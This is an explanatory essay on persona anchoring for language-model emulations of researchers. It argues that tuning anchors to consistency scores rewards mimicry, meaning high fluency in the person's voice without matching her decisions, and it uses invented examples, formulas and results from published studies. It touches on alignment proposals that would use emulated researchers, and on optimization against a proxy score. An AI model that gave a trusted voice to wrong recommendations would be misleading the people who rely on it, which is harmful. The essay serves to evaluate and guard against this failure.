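# How Tuning Persona Anchoring to Consistency Scores Can Reward Mimicry

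## Emulating a particular researcher, and what anchoring is meant to preserve

An emulation is a language-model system that a developer sets up to answer and decide as a particular individual would. The developer gives a general-purpose model some of what the person has left on record, such as papers, notes, talks or correspondence, or a profile distilled from it, and instructs the model to respond as that person. The result can be convincing for a few exchanges, but over longer use it tends to revert to the underlying model's habits. Developers use a family of techniques called persona anchoring to keep it in character. They usually judge these techniques by consistency scores, which are automatic measures of how well the output fits the persona. A good score does not necessarily mean that the emulation still decides as the person would, which is what matters for research.

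*MirrorMind* (2025) emulates a scientist by storing their papers in small retrievable pieces, summarising how their interests changed from one period to the next, and maintaining a graph of their concepts and methodological preferences. When a question comes in, the software loads the graph into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), finds the period of the scientist's career that the question touches, and retrieves matching passages for the model to work from. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) includes a simpler set of prompts, which have a model read several papers by one researcher and condense them into a profile of the researcher's basic assumptions, ways of framing a problem, style of argument, favourite terms, and methods they avoid. The profile's stated purpose is to make a model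 write exactly like the researcher, which is a narrower aim than making it choose like the researcher.

### Where the proposal comes from

Interest in emulating researchers comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment may need more research than people can finish before very capable systems arrive, so several authors have considered using imitations of alignment researchers to do it.

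Alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked through the basic idea well before today's language models, in a blog post preserved on Arbital as *Against mimicry*. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. The appeal is safety, since such a system will not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought that some obvious objections had answers. For instance, if the human is bad at the task, another AI can help, and the copycat can imitate the pair. He still concluded that the approach has a serious flaw, which comes from using similarity as the target. A companion piece, Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, describes one way to train an imitator, which is to fit a classifier that distinguishes human behaviour from AI behaviour while training the AI to fool it. Tuning an emulation against an in-character classifier, a model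 that distinguishes the person's text from other text, is a version of this method.

Large language models made the proposal more concrete. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat such a model as a predictor and ask what one could safely have it predict. They propose useful human output, and their standard example is the results of humans doing AI safety research. They consider it much more dangerous to ask for another AI's output, because that AI may be unsafe. They also point out that, in every emulation, a prompt can condition the model only on observations, never directly on facts. A developer can ask for the text that would follow a title announcing a solution to alignment, but that text may not contain a solution, or even the model's best attempt at one.

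A month later, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It proposes systems that reproduce human thought processes, and its test is whether the emulations could replace the humans in any scheme that relies on them without much change in behaviour. Conjecture hoped that such systems would greatly speed up alignment work. But the company wanted to emulate human-like reasoning in general, and expected that emotions, values and desires could largely be left out. Leaving them out would defeat the purpose of emulating a named researcher, because a good part of what makes one researcher's judgement valuable is what that researcher cares about and distrusts.

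John Wentworth makes the plainest argument for copying actual researchers in *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*. He writes that simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and might do better because they can run faster. Most of the post is about the difficulties. The useful output is whatever the researchers have not worked out yet, so the model has to go well beyond the writing it learned from. But if it generalizes too well, a request for an essay from the distant future may return the predicted writings of some future AI under the researcher's name. And if a researcher will only repeat the same themes for decades, there is little point in asking for the later essays.

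Finished papers provide little material for emulating a particular researcher. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that alignment researchers record their intermediate work (version histories, screens, keystrokes, meetings, running commentary) so that later models can imitate their workflows and thinking styles.

Automated alignment research can also do without a person to imitate. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner study agents that propose training methods, and measure the results on public safety benchmarks. That works where a benchmark exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A trusted researcher's judgement seems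 an attractive substitute for the missing benchmark on these tasks, but emulating it does not remove the flaws, since the researcher can be wrong too. At best, an emulation supplies more of the judgement the field would have relied on anyway.

### Drift, and the anchors against it

Persona drift is movement away from the assigned persona as a session grows longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) collects the suspected causes. One is attention decay, in which the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so the persona instructions have less influence on each new word. Transformers, the architecture behind these models, may also lack an equivalent of the human ability to concentrate harder as distractions increase. Sycophancy could make drift worse, because training rewards agreeable and socially expected answers, which works against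 personas that depart from them, including those of many good researchers.

A persona that drifts usually moves toward the model's default. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes answers that revert to the base model's generic tendencies and override the details set at the start. An emulated researcher that drifted this way would give the advice any competent model might give, but under the researcher's name. Drift also occurs outside role-play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks it in the default assistant persona, which a model has when nobody assigns it a role, and *ContextEcho* (2026) follows the same persona through coding sessions that can run to thousands of steps. Those sessions resemble research work much more than a chat does.

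Drift can be hard to notice. According to Leins and colleagues, a model can keep giving persona-consistent answers to direct questions while its spontaneous behaviour in open conversation degrades. Stopping the emulation every hour to ask the model what the researcher believes is therefore a weak check.

Developers have four main kinds of anchor, and each comes with settings that someone has to choose:

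- Retrieval places relevant passages from the person's writings in front of the model before it answers, and the developer decides how many passages and from which years.
- Re-inserted persona text repeats the persona description during the session, in full or as a reminder of a sentence or two, at intervals that the developer sets.
- Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal state along a learned direction of the kind that *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) mentions, needs a choice of direction and of strength.
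- Fine-tuning trains the model further, on the person's writings or against a reward, so the developer has to pick the data or the reward and decide when to stop.

An anchor can preserve only the traits it encodes. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* describes how compressing a complicated persona into a single vector keeps the dominant features, such as broad political orientation, and loses secondary ones. A researcher's broad outlook would probably survive too, but the exceptions to it might not ("she distrusts benchmarks, except this one"). A research decision can easily depend on such an exception.

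### Sounding like the person and choosing like the person

Presentation fidelity is how closely the emulation sounds like the person and states the person's known views. Decision fidelity is how closely its choices match those the person makes, or would make, in the same situation.

Suppose a researcher builds probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model is lying. Her latest probe does well on its test set, and she has the computing budget for one more experiment this month. Her emulation might advise:

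> That's a nice number, but I don't believe it yet. Before we write it up, let's try to disprove it by running the same probe on a much larger model.

Or it might advise:

> That's a nice number, but I don't believe it yet. Let's try to disprove it before we write it up. I'd leave the larger model alone and run the probe on transcripts in which the model only quotes someone else's lie.

Both answers have her opening, her slogan and her suspicion of good results, so a colleague who had read all her papers could accept either. But she would run only the experiment with the quoted lies, because she once lost half a year to a probe that had learned to detect the topic of lying, an episode she never published. The emulation that recommends the larger model matches her voice and her stated views but spends her budget on the wrong experiment. If it does this across many decisions, it is engaged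 in mimicry, which means high presentation fidelity without matching decision fidelity.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, similarly distinguishes "communicative" fidelity from decision fidelity in simulated customers. Chen considers a simulator faithful if, after the same conversation history, its customers are in each state (exploring, considering, resisting and so on) in the same proportions as real ones. Chen also asks for a match among buyers and non-buyers separately, since errors in opposite directions could cancel in the total.

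Matching proportions is too lenient a test for emulating one person. Suppose the researcher picks the riskier project in three cases out of ten, and her emulation picks it in three of the other seven. The proportions match exactly, but the two make the same choice in only four of the ten cases. For an individual, it is more natural to measure agreement case by case. If *p(x)* is the person's choice in situation *x* and *e(x)* is the emulation's, decision fidelity over a set of situations is the share of them in which *e(x) = p(x)*.

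That leaves open how the person arrives at *p(x)*. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) separates recall of the facts about someone from interpretation, which is how that person turns facts into judgements and decisions. Gulaya also built the pipeline that the preprint tests, so its results should be read with care, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. An emulation could retrieve every sentence the researcher ever published about probes and still weigh them differently than she does.

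Many uses need little more than presentation fidelity. A game character has to sound right and remember its own story, but nobody is worse off if it makes a different choice than the original would have. The same is mostly true of a companion app, at least until the user starts treating its advice as the person's own. *DeepConnect* (2026) is closer to science. It simulates a potential collaborator from the abstracts of that researcher's publications, so that a user can rehearse questions before making contact, and its instructions tell the model to acknowledge topics outside the researcher's documented expertise. This kind of rehearsal requires little more than the researcher's known views.

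Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that open-ended research means picking a direction before there is any verifiable objective. No test can identify a bad pick when it is made, and months later the results cover only the direction pursued. Wentworth's argument that simulated researchers do no worse than the real ones holds only if they choose as the real ones would. Matching a researcher's prose style doesn't help with that, and it may do harm if colleagues who would question an anonymous model defer to a familiar voice.

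Decision fidelity differs from good judgement, because an emulation that copies a person faithfully will also copy their mistakes. Trehan and Chopra decline to treat human authors' choices as objectively correct.

### Why a consistency score is tempting

Measuring decision fidelity is laborious because someone has to write realistic research decisions, and the researcher being emulated has to make them. Even *TIGER* (2026), which trains a separate reward model for each researcher, needs that researcher to rate candidate ideas as training data.

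A consistency score avoids all this. Software compares the output with a description of the persona or with the person's writings, using a classifier, a measure of textual similarity or a second language model as judge. It can score every reply automatically and at little expense, and the person need not know that the emulation exists. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use such scores as training rewards for simulated patients, students and chat partners, and cite the method's ability to scale without human feedback annotations as an advantage. A developer with four kinds of anchor and a dozen settings for each can rank every combination overnight.

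Tuning to the consistency score runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is optimized. In untuned emulations, a low score may well go with decisions unlike the researcher's, since a model that has lost track of its persona probably both writes and chooses like a generic assistant. But tuning favours whatever raises the score, and a researcher's turns of phrase are much easier to reproduce than her judgement.

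Christiano's Arbital post describes an extreme case in a thought experiment. A human successfully stacks blocks in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way nearly indistinguishable from the human's. The robot is rewarded for resembling the human. Because the human never stacks the blocks that slowly, a robot that always succeeds slowly agrees with the human in 0% of trials, while one that always knocks the pile over agrees in 5%. By this and several other natural measures, the robot that fails every time is the best imitation, even though the human wanted slow, successful stacking.

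A language model may be able to reproduce a researcher's prose almost perfectly but her judgement only in part. Its most useful answer might reach the decision she would, but in flat, generic sentences and through reasoning she would never have written down. A score that rewards resemblance to her writing would rank that answer below a fluent imitation that recommends the wrong experiment.

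## What the common consistency scores measure

The following case, scores included, is invented. It compares the marks that an in-character classifier, an embedding-similarity score and a language-model judge might give to two answers. The researcher who builds lie-detecting probes has spent six weeks on whether her probe reacts before a model begins a lie or only once the lie is under way. She has found a faint early reaction in two models out of five, and in one of those two it vanished on a rerun. She would drop this line of experiments. Two versions of her emulation, with different anchor settings, advise a colleague as follows:

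> Answer A: Two out of five is a nice number, but I don't believe it yet. Let's try to disprove it. I'd rerun the other three models with longer prompts, and if the effect is still there in a month we can start asking what causes it.

> Answer B: I recommend ending this line of experiments. The results differ between models, and one of them did not replicate. Another question would make better use of the remaining budget.

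| | Recommendation | Classifier | Embedding cosine | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Continue (she would not) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 9/10 |
| Answer B | Stop (as she would) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 6/10 |

A developer who compared the two versions by any of these scores would keep the one that wrote Answer A. Averaging the scores, with the judge's mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1, leads to the same choice, since Answer A averages 0.90 and the other answer 0.55. The three scores agree because each responds mostly to wording, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

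### In-character classifiers

To build an in-character classifier, a developer collects one pile of text by the person and another by other authors, and trains a model to tell them apart. Its score for a new text *x* is *P*(person | *x*), the estimated probability that the text belongs in the person's pile. In the simplest version, the software counts features of the text, such as how often each word or letter sequence occurs, and training gives each feature a weight:

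log [*P*(person | *x*) / *P*(others | *x*)] = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

Here *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the features, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are their weights, and *b* is a constant. Larger classifiers use features learned by a neural network but have the same training goal.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person wrote a text equal the relative size of the two piles multiplied by *P*(*x* | person) / *P*(*x* | others), which is how much likelier the text is from her than from the other authors. A harmless verbal habit that nobody else has can therefore change the score a lot, while a habit of thought that she shares with the other authors has no effect, even if all her research depends on it. In the example, 0.93 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 and 0.41 to odds of about 0.7 to 1, so the classifier's odds that she wrote Answer A are about nineteen times its odds that she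 wrote Answer B. A few contractions and the phrase "let's try to disprove it" could easily account for the whole difference.

The choice of other authors determines what the classifier learns. If the second pile is general web text, the classifier can separate the piles by topic alone, and any competent paragraph about probes will score well. If it consists of papers by her closest colleagues, the classifier has to rely more on style. If it consists of the underlying model's own output, the classifier might detect persona drift reasonably well, but it could give a high score to anything that doesn't read like a chatbot.

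The classifier is unlikely to learn her decisions from any of these piles. Most sentences contain no decision, and those that do are not distinctive, since every researcher sometimes writes that it is time to stop. Stopping is characteristic of her only in relation to the results she had at the time, and the classifier receives only the reply. It will usually miss a swap of "stop" for "continue", a different experiment at the top of the list, or a lower standard for believing a result.

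If a classifier mainly measures style, a developer could measure style directly. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) argue for doing this with the simulated customers that companies use to test customer-service software. They use two fixed calculations instead of language-model judges, which they consider expensive and subjective.

The first calculation tests whether the personas are distinguishable. It represents each conversation by its sequences of two to four characters, gives less weight to sequences that are common across conversations, and computes how similar every pair of conversations is. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Every persona goes through the same scenarios so that differences in topic don't raise the score. Anyone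 who trains an in-character classifier could take the same precaution by having the other authors answer the same questions as the person.

The second calculation, a rank correlation, measures whether the personas that the developer told to hedge more, or to ask more questions, do so. Konnelly and colleagues compared personas written as target rates for such features with personas written as adjectives and example phrases. For GPT-5-mini, using target rates raised the distinguishability figure from 0.449 to 0.636 and the rank correlation from 0.153 to 0.573, while the Gemini models' scores hardly changed.

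These measures also have weaknesses. The study is a pilot with five conversations per persona in each condition. Distinguishability rose with transcript length (a correlation of 0.79 across the five software agents that the simulated customers talked to). Personas defined mostly by a lack of quirks, such as the busy multitasker, stayed at about chance with every model. A researcher who writes short, plain notes might be just as hard to recognise, even in text she wrote herself.

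Konnelly and colleagues also state that their measures leave out whether the simulated customer achieves its goal and whether its replies make sense in context. This is an advantage for someone tuning an anchor, because people are unlikely to mistake a count of hedges for a measure of research judgement. They could easily make that mistake with a mark of 9/10 for "consistency with the persona".

### Embedding similarity

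An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and its training pushes passages with similar content towards similar directions. The usual comparison between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A developer can score an emulation's output *y* against the person's passages *d*₁ to *d*ₙ by taking the cosine between *y* and the average of the passage vectors. The developer can instead take the cosine between *y* and the closest passage, max cos(*y*, *d*ᵢ).

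Comparing an answer with the average of a person's writing favors answers about her usual topics. If she usually writes about probes, lies and test sets, an answer full of those terms will score well whatever it recommends, while her own first thoughts on an unfamiliar problem would score badly. Averaging also hides her exceptions. If she has argued for larger models in some papers and against them in others, the average falls somewhere between and doesn't show when she would take each position.

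The nearest-passage score is easier to inflate. An emulation that copies a stored passage word for word gets exactly 1, even if the passage has nothing to do with the question. Retrieval anchors make copying likely, and the score may then compare the answer with the same passages the anchor supplied. Retrieving more passages could therefore raise the score through copying alone.

Reversing a decision changes little of a text. If Answer A advised against rerunning the three models, its topic and nearly all of its words would stay the same. How far the vector moves depends on the embedding model, and a developer can measure this by reversing the recommendation in about twenty of the person's passages and changing nothing else. If the cosine falls by less than it normally varies between two genuine passages, the score can't reliably detect the reversal.

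Embedding scores can vary little between models. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had seven language models imitate microblog users, Telegram users and characters from novels, and compared each reply with what the user or character actually said. On BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts by their embeddings, the models' averages ranged only from 75.8 to 76.9 out of 100. In a ranking test judged by GPT-5, the same models scored from 37.4% to 48.5%, where guessing would give 25%. BERTScore varied far more with the source of the text than with the model, from about 63 for the Chinese microblogs to 84 for the novels. A cosine such as 0.86 is therefore hard to interpret without scores for comparable texts.

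This comparison doesn't test reversed choices on their own. Du and colleagues also found that BERTScore and two word-overlap measures ranked the models in broadly the same order as the judge. But an embedding-style score that barely separates models of very different ability is unlikely to change much when one verb changes.

Embedding similarity can also bias the selection of test questions. For the microblog questions, Du and colleagues ranked candidates by how much more the true reply resembled the user's record than the closest wrong option did, and kept the top 2,000. This gives clean questions but tends to discard cases where people said something unlike their record. Questions about such cases are some of the most valuable for testing a researcher's emulation.

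### Language-model judges

Unlike cosine similarity, a language-model judge can handle negation and follow an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues preferred judges to trained classifiers because classifiers may miss subtle contradictions. Whether a judge detects a wrong decision depends largely on what the developer gives it for comparison.

Abdulhai and colleagues use three scores of this kind as training rewards. In the formulas, the simulated speaker produces *T* lines, *r*₁ to *r*ₜ, and the judge *J* returns 1 for "consistent" and 0 for "inconsistent".

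- Prompt-to-line consistency is (1/*T*) Σ *J*(persona, *r*ₜ), the share of lines that the judge finds compatible with the persona description.
- Line-to-line consistency is (1/(*T* − 1)) Σ min *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), where the sum starts at the second line and the minimum runs over all earlier lines *i* < *t*. A line scores 0 if it contradicts even one of them.
- Question-and-answer consistency is (1/*TK*) ΣΣ **1**[*J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ) = 1]. It is the share of correct answers when the speaker answers the same *K* questions about its persona after every line, where *a*ₖ is the reference answer and *â*ₜₖ is the answer after line *t*.

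For prompt-to-line consistency, the judge (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) receives each line without the rest of the conversation. One published transcript shows the effect. The persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery, but the simulated Ethan claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work for a search-and-rescue charity. The judge marks this as inconsistent. Two lines later, he explains how he joined the charity and says he has been there for over five years. The judge passes that line because a passion for conservation fits the description, even though Ethan's job in the persona is at the brewery.

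For line-to-line consistency, the judge receives the earlier lines but no persona description, so an emulation that always advises continuing every doubtful experiment would get full marks. Abdulhai and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model in open-ended conversation scored 0.992 from line to line but only 0.619 against the persona, so it often contradicted its description even though it almost never contradicted itself.

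The question-and-answer score partly measures whether a model can look something up. The judge model writes both the questions and the reference answers from the persona description, which the simulated speaker can also see when it answers. This can be true even of questions about what the persona would do in a given situation, which make the score look closer to a test of decisions. Suppose the researcher's profile says that she tries to disprove her own results. A generated question might be about what she does with an ambiguous finding, with "tries to disprove it" as the reference answer, and the emulation behind Answer A would get it right.

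In open-ended conversation, prompt-to-line and line-to-line verdicts mostly agreed with each other, but the question-and-answer verdicts agreed with them less. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that surface coherence can hide unstable beliefs. Some of the disagreement may be error in the question-and-answer score, since its verdicts in that setting matched human raters only 49.6% of the time, the lowest figure in their validation. In the teaching dialogues, question-and-answer and line-to-line verdicts did align.

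#### How well judges match human readers

To validate the scores, Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate snippets of dialogue from 1 to 6 for consistency and counted 4 or more as "consistent". In their tables, the judge agreed with the human raters 80.03% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.552. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) The human raters agreed with one another 72.91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.303.

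These figures need some caution, because the same paper's running text gives different averages. It reports 76.73% agreement and a kappa of 0.400 between the judge and humans, and 69.16% and 0.063 among humans. The nine rows behind the first pair average 80.69% and 0.546. In one row the kappa, 0.504, is higher than the raw agreement of 49.60%, which cannot happen if both are computed from the same labels. In every version the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, so that finding is probably right. But the raters' poor agreement with each other suggests that readers don't share a clear idea of what "consistent" means.

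Other studies report closer agreement. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. Du and colleagues compared their GPT-5 judge with three annotators on 50 items each for ranking and scoring. For ranking, kappa was 0.646 between judge and humans and 0.673 among humans. For scoring, the rank correlations were 0.591 and 0.605. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) provides weaker evidence, since the only annotator was one of the paper's authors and the result was "fair alignment" in most settings. Together, these results make it plausible that a good recent judge's scores match the impression a text makes on a reader.

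However, the reader's impression is the wrong standard for an emulated researcher. The raters in these studies were not the people or characters whose personas they rated. A judge could agree perfectly with the researcher's closest colleagues and still accept Answer A.

#### What sways a judge

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges have the more basic ability to tell who is speaking. Each item is a two-turn dialogue from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video. The model is told who speaks first and has to identify the second speaker from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human volunteers.

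In one of the failures, Harry Potter wonders in his thoughts why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone answers him by name. Human readers conclude that the speaker is Ron. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron 10%, on the grounds that the reply was too measured for Ron. The model gave tone more weight than explicit evidence in the text. A judge that did the same with an emulation would accept a wrong recommendation if it was written in the right voice.

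The models' failure is more informative than the size of the gap between them and the human volunteers. Zhou and colleagues kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker no more than 50% confidence, and they tested the volunteers on a separate sample of items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, especially since reasoning models already had an advantage. Fine-tuning on role-play data made identification worse in the models tested.

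The 9/10 in the example comes from a holistic judge, which gives a single overall grade. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how such judges overrate fluent answers that are out of character, a failure they call "holistic appraisal hallucination". They also found that results changed noticeably when they replaced a 5-point scale with a 7-point one, and varied with the judge model and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Two developers could therefore rank the same anchors differently because one used a longer scale.

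An alternative score, PRISM, has a judge model assess three aspects of a reply separately: how it frames the task, its stance towards the other speaker, and its linguistic style. The judge labels each aspect "aligned", "indeterminate" or "contradictory", which are defined for each persona. For the stance of a very agreeable persona, for example, "aligned" means warm and accommodating, and "contradictory" means blunt. The PRISM score is the probability the judge assigns to "aligned", averaged over the three aspects.

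On the hardest of the three test sets, a method succeeds when it scores the in-character reply above every near miss. PRISM with a Qwen2.5 model succeeded in 68.2% of cases, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.4 as a holistic judge. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring rule, which counts ties as failures. Judges that give whole marks out of five often produce ties, which almost never happen with probabilities. One holistic judge succeeded in only 3.9% of cases, far below what random scores without ties would achieve. GPT-5.4 was ahead of PRISM on all three test sets when the measure was the chance that a random in-character reply outscores a random out-of-character one, with half credit for ties.

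PRISM's more important limit for decision fidelity is that none of its three aspects is the decision. Answers A and B both frame the task as advice about an experiment. If the researcher's profile calls for a sceptical, collegial stance and short informal sentences, PRISM will probably score Answer A higher, for three separate reasons.

Du and colleagues divide persona fidelity into six capabilities. Three concern what someone says (opinion consistency, memory recall and logical reasoning), and three concern how they say it (lexical fidelity, persona tone and syntactic style). Models did best on lexical fidelity and opinion consistency and worst on tone and memory, which is some evidence against the idea that an emulation always gets the voice right before the views. But the opinions tested were mostly stances in short online replies or lines of dialogue, which are much easier to infer from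 a person's record than whether she would abandon six weeks of work.

Their scoring rubric is more useful for the present problem because it compares the output with what the person really replied in that situation. A reply with a contradictory opinion gets 1 out of 5. One with the right opinion but a flattened tone gets 3, and a 4 requires the opinion and the reasoning to match, with only small differences in style. If the researcher's own answer was to stop, Answer A should get 1 and Answer B about 3, which reverses the order in the table. The same model can be the judge in both cases, and the result changes because the judge has the person's decision to compare with.

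A score based on a description may also penalise justified changes of tone or perspective, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge of their own scores. For example, a researcher who gives up a favourite method after seeing good evidence against it contradicts her profile, and an emulation that did the same would score lower.

### Scoring the person's own unseen text

A score of 0.93 means little until the developer knows what the real person's own writing would score. The developer can find out by running the same scoring software on text the person wrote that wasn't used to build the emulation or the score. That text must be absent from the classifier's training data, the embedding index, and the material used to write the judge's persona description. Unpublished notes and emails are better than papers, which may be in the underlying model's training data.

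The text should also resemble the emulation's answers in kind and length. If the emulation gives advice on experiments, the fair comparison is her advice on experiments, cut to passages of similar size. Her abstracts would differ from the emulation's advice for reasons unrelated to the persona, and longer passages would give a style measure more evidence.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that forty such passages get classifier scores between 0.48 and 0.88, with a median of 0.72. Answer A's 0.93 is then higher than the score of any of the forty. If it came from the same distribution as her own passages, the chance of this would be 1 in 41. One such answer could be luck, but an emulation that regularly scores above her whole range is probably a caricature, with more of the traits the classifier associates with her than her own writing has.

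Caricatures score well because the classifier's formula adds to the total for each of the persona's habits, so a text that displays all of them at once gets the highest score. Real people spread their habits over many pages and write some paragraphs without any. Konnelly and colleagues saw something similar when they specified personas by the rates of their habits. Style scores rose, but some models met the targets mechanically, by repeating "Thank you so much!" and putting "um" at the start of a sentence.

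The same check is also useful for the embedding score and the judge. If the judge gives her genuine notes 7/10 on average, a 9/10 for generated text is not a sign of success. Her low-scoring passages are also worth reading, because they may contain exceptions that the persona description leaves out, such as the one benchmark she trusts.

This check can detect an exaggerated style, but it can't show whether she would have made the same decision. With one fewer slogan, Answer A might score 0.72, her median, and still recommend another month of experiments that she would have dropped.

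## Checking whether a consistency score tracks decisions

Before tuning anything to a consistency score, a developer can check whether the score tracks decisions. One way is to rerun a decision without the persona and see whether the choice changes. Another is to give the emulation a real person's history up to the moment of a choice, then compare its choice with the person's. Researchers have tried both, but on fictional characters and customers of a matchmaking service, so their numbers may not apply to emulated researchers.

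### Rerunning a decision without the persona

The persona-removal test compares what a model recommends when told to emulate a researcher with what it recommends without that instruction. If it recommends dropping an experiment in both cases, the recommendation may be right, but the developer has no reason to attribute it to the anchor.

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. The researchers stopped each story somewhat past the middle and had each of six language models play the main characters from there. Each character had a persona card listing traits, manner of speaking, relationships, private knowledge and typical reactions. Nothing in the software pushed the plot towards a particular ending. The researchers kept only stories that none of the models could recognise or continue from memory.

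A judge model went through the finished replays and listed 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences. It placed each choice on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line (by force, threats, theft or deception). The test then needs three things for each decision point:

- *I*, the implied set, contains the step that best fits the persona card, and sometimes a neighbouring step that the card also supports. The judge picks it without seeing what the character did.
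- *y* is the step the character took.
- *y*⁰ is the step the model took when Zhang and colleagues replaced the card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and reran that moment. The model still had the character's name, location and memories of events, and the replay so far.

adherence = *P*(*y* ∈ *I*)

efficacy = *P*(*y* ∈ *I* and *y*⁰ ≠ *y*)

Adherence is the share of choices that fit the card. Efficacy is the share that fit the card and came out differently without it.

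In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, want to collect their pay and leave a manor, but its owner, Isolde, orders them into separate rooms. When GPT-5.5 plays Caspar with his card, he refuses, as the card implies. Without the card, he heads for the room she chose, so the decision counts towards both rates. Isolde's card puts her supremacy above any moral restraint, and when Claude Sonnet 5 plays her, she confirms this in every interview. But when the card implies a forceful act, she does something more cautious. The model makes the same choice without the card, so this decision counts towards neither rate.

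This study's consistency score comes from interviews. At five points in each replay, the model answers nine questions in character about traits, relationships and knowledge, and the judge deducts marks from 100 for answers that contradict the card. Every model averaged between 87 and 96 on each of the three topics.

| Model | Traits score | Adherence | Efficacy | Choice fit the card where the default did not | Correlation of traits score and efficacy |
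|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.4 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.9 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 59% | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.3 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 36% | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.3 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 68% | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.7 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 54% | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 60% | +0.02 |

The adherence and efficacy figures cover the 2,824 decision points of characters who passed a check on their interviews. To pass, a character needed at least 80 points for both traits and relationships in four of the five interviews, and could not know another character's secrets.

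Even without the card, the models' choices fell in the implied set at 72 to 81% of decision points, depending on the model, so an adherence of 0.86 does not by itself show that the persona controls decisions. A developer who reported adherence alone would mostly be reporting how often the model's default choices happen to fit the characters.

Efficacy can be low even when personas influence decisions, though, because a persona has nothing to correct when the model's default already fits the card. At the roughly one quarter of decision points where the default didn't fit, the character acted as the card implied in 54 to 68% of cases under five models and in 36% under Gemini. These percentages are more useful than efficacy for judging an anchor. Gemini's efficacy of 0.07 is low partly because its default fit the cards more often than any other model's, but the 36% suggests that its personas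 were also weaker where they were needed.

When the characters departed from their cards, they were often more cautious than the card implied. If the card implied crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% or less when the card implied yielding, holding or pressing. An emulated researcher might have similar trouble making blunt decisions, such as ending a colleague's favourite project, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

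Some of the efficacy is probably chance. The models ran with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same prompt can lead to a different choice on a second try. Zhang and colleagues assume that their coarse scale absorbs this variation, but they don't report a second run with the card in place, which would have measured it. Subtracting their figures shows that at 6 to 9% of decision points, the choice made with the card didn't fit it but still changed when the card was removed. Those changes are hard to attribute to the cards. If chance also altered a few percent of the choices that did fit, a good part of Gemini's efficacy of 0.07 could be noise.

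The reused history introduces an error in the other direction. The models had written the story up to each decision point with the cards in place, so some of the persona's influence remains after its removal. Zhang and colleagues show that the share of choices the persona truly changed lies between efficacy and adherence, under two assumptions:

- If the card changed a choice, the new choice fits the card.
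- If the card did not change a choice, the rerun without it reproduces that choice.

For GPT-5.5, the bounds are 17% and 86%, which leaves a great deal open, and random variation breaks the second assumption anyway.

The labels themselves are a model's opinion. When the three authors labelled a sample by hand, their labels gave an efficacy of 0.18 and the judge's gave 0.25, so the judge may overstate what the personas did. (The sample deliberately contained extra disagreements between persona and default, so neither figure estimates the overall rate.)

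### Interview scores and choices

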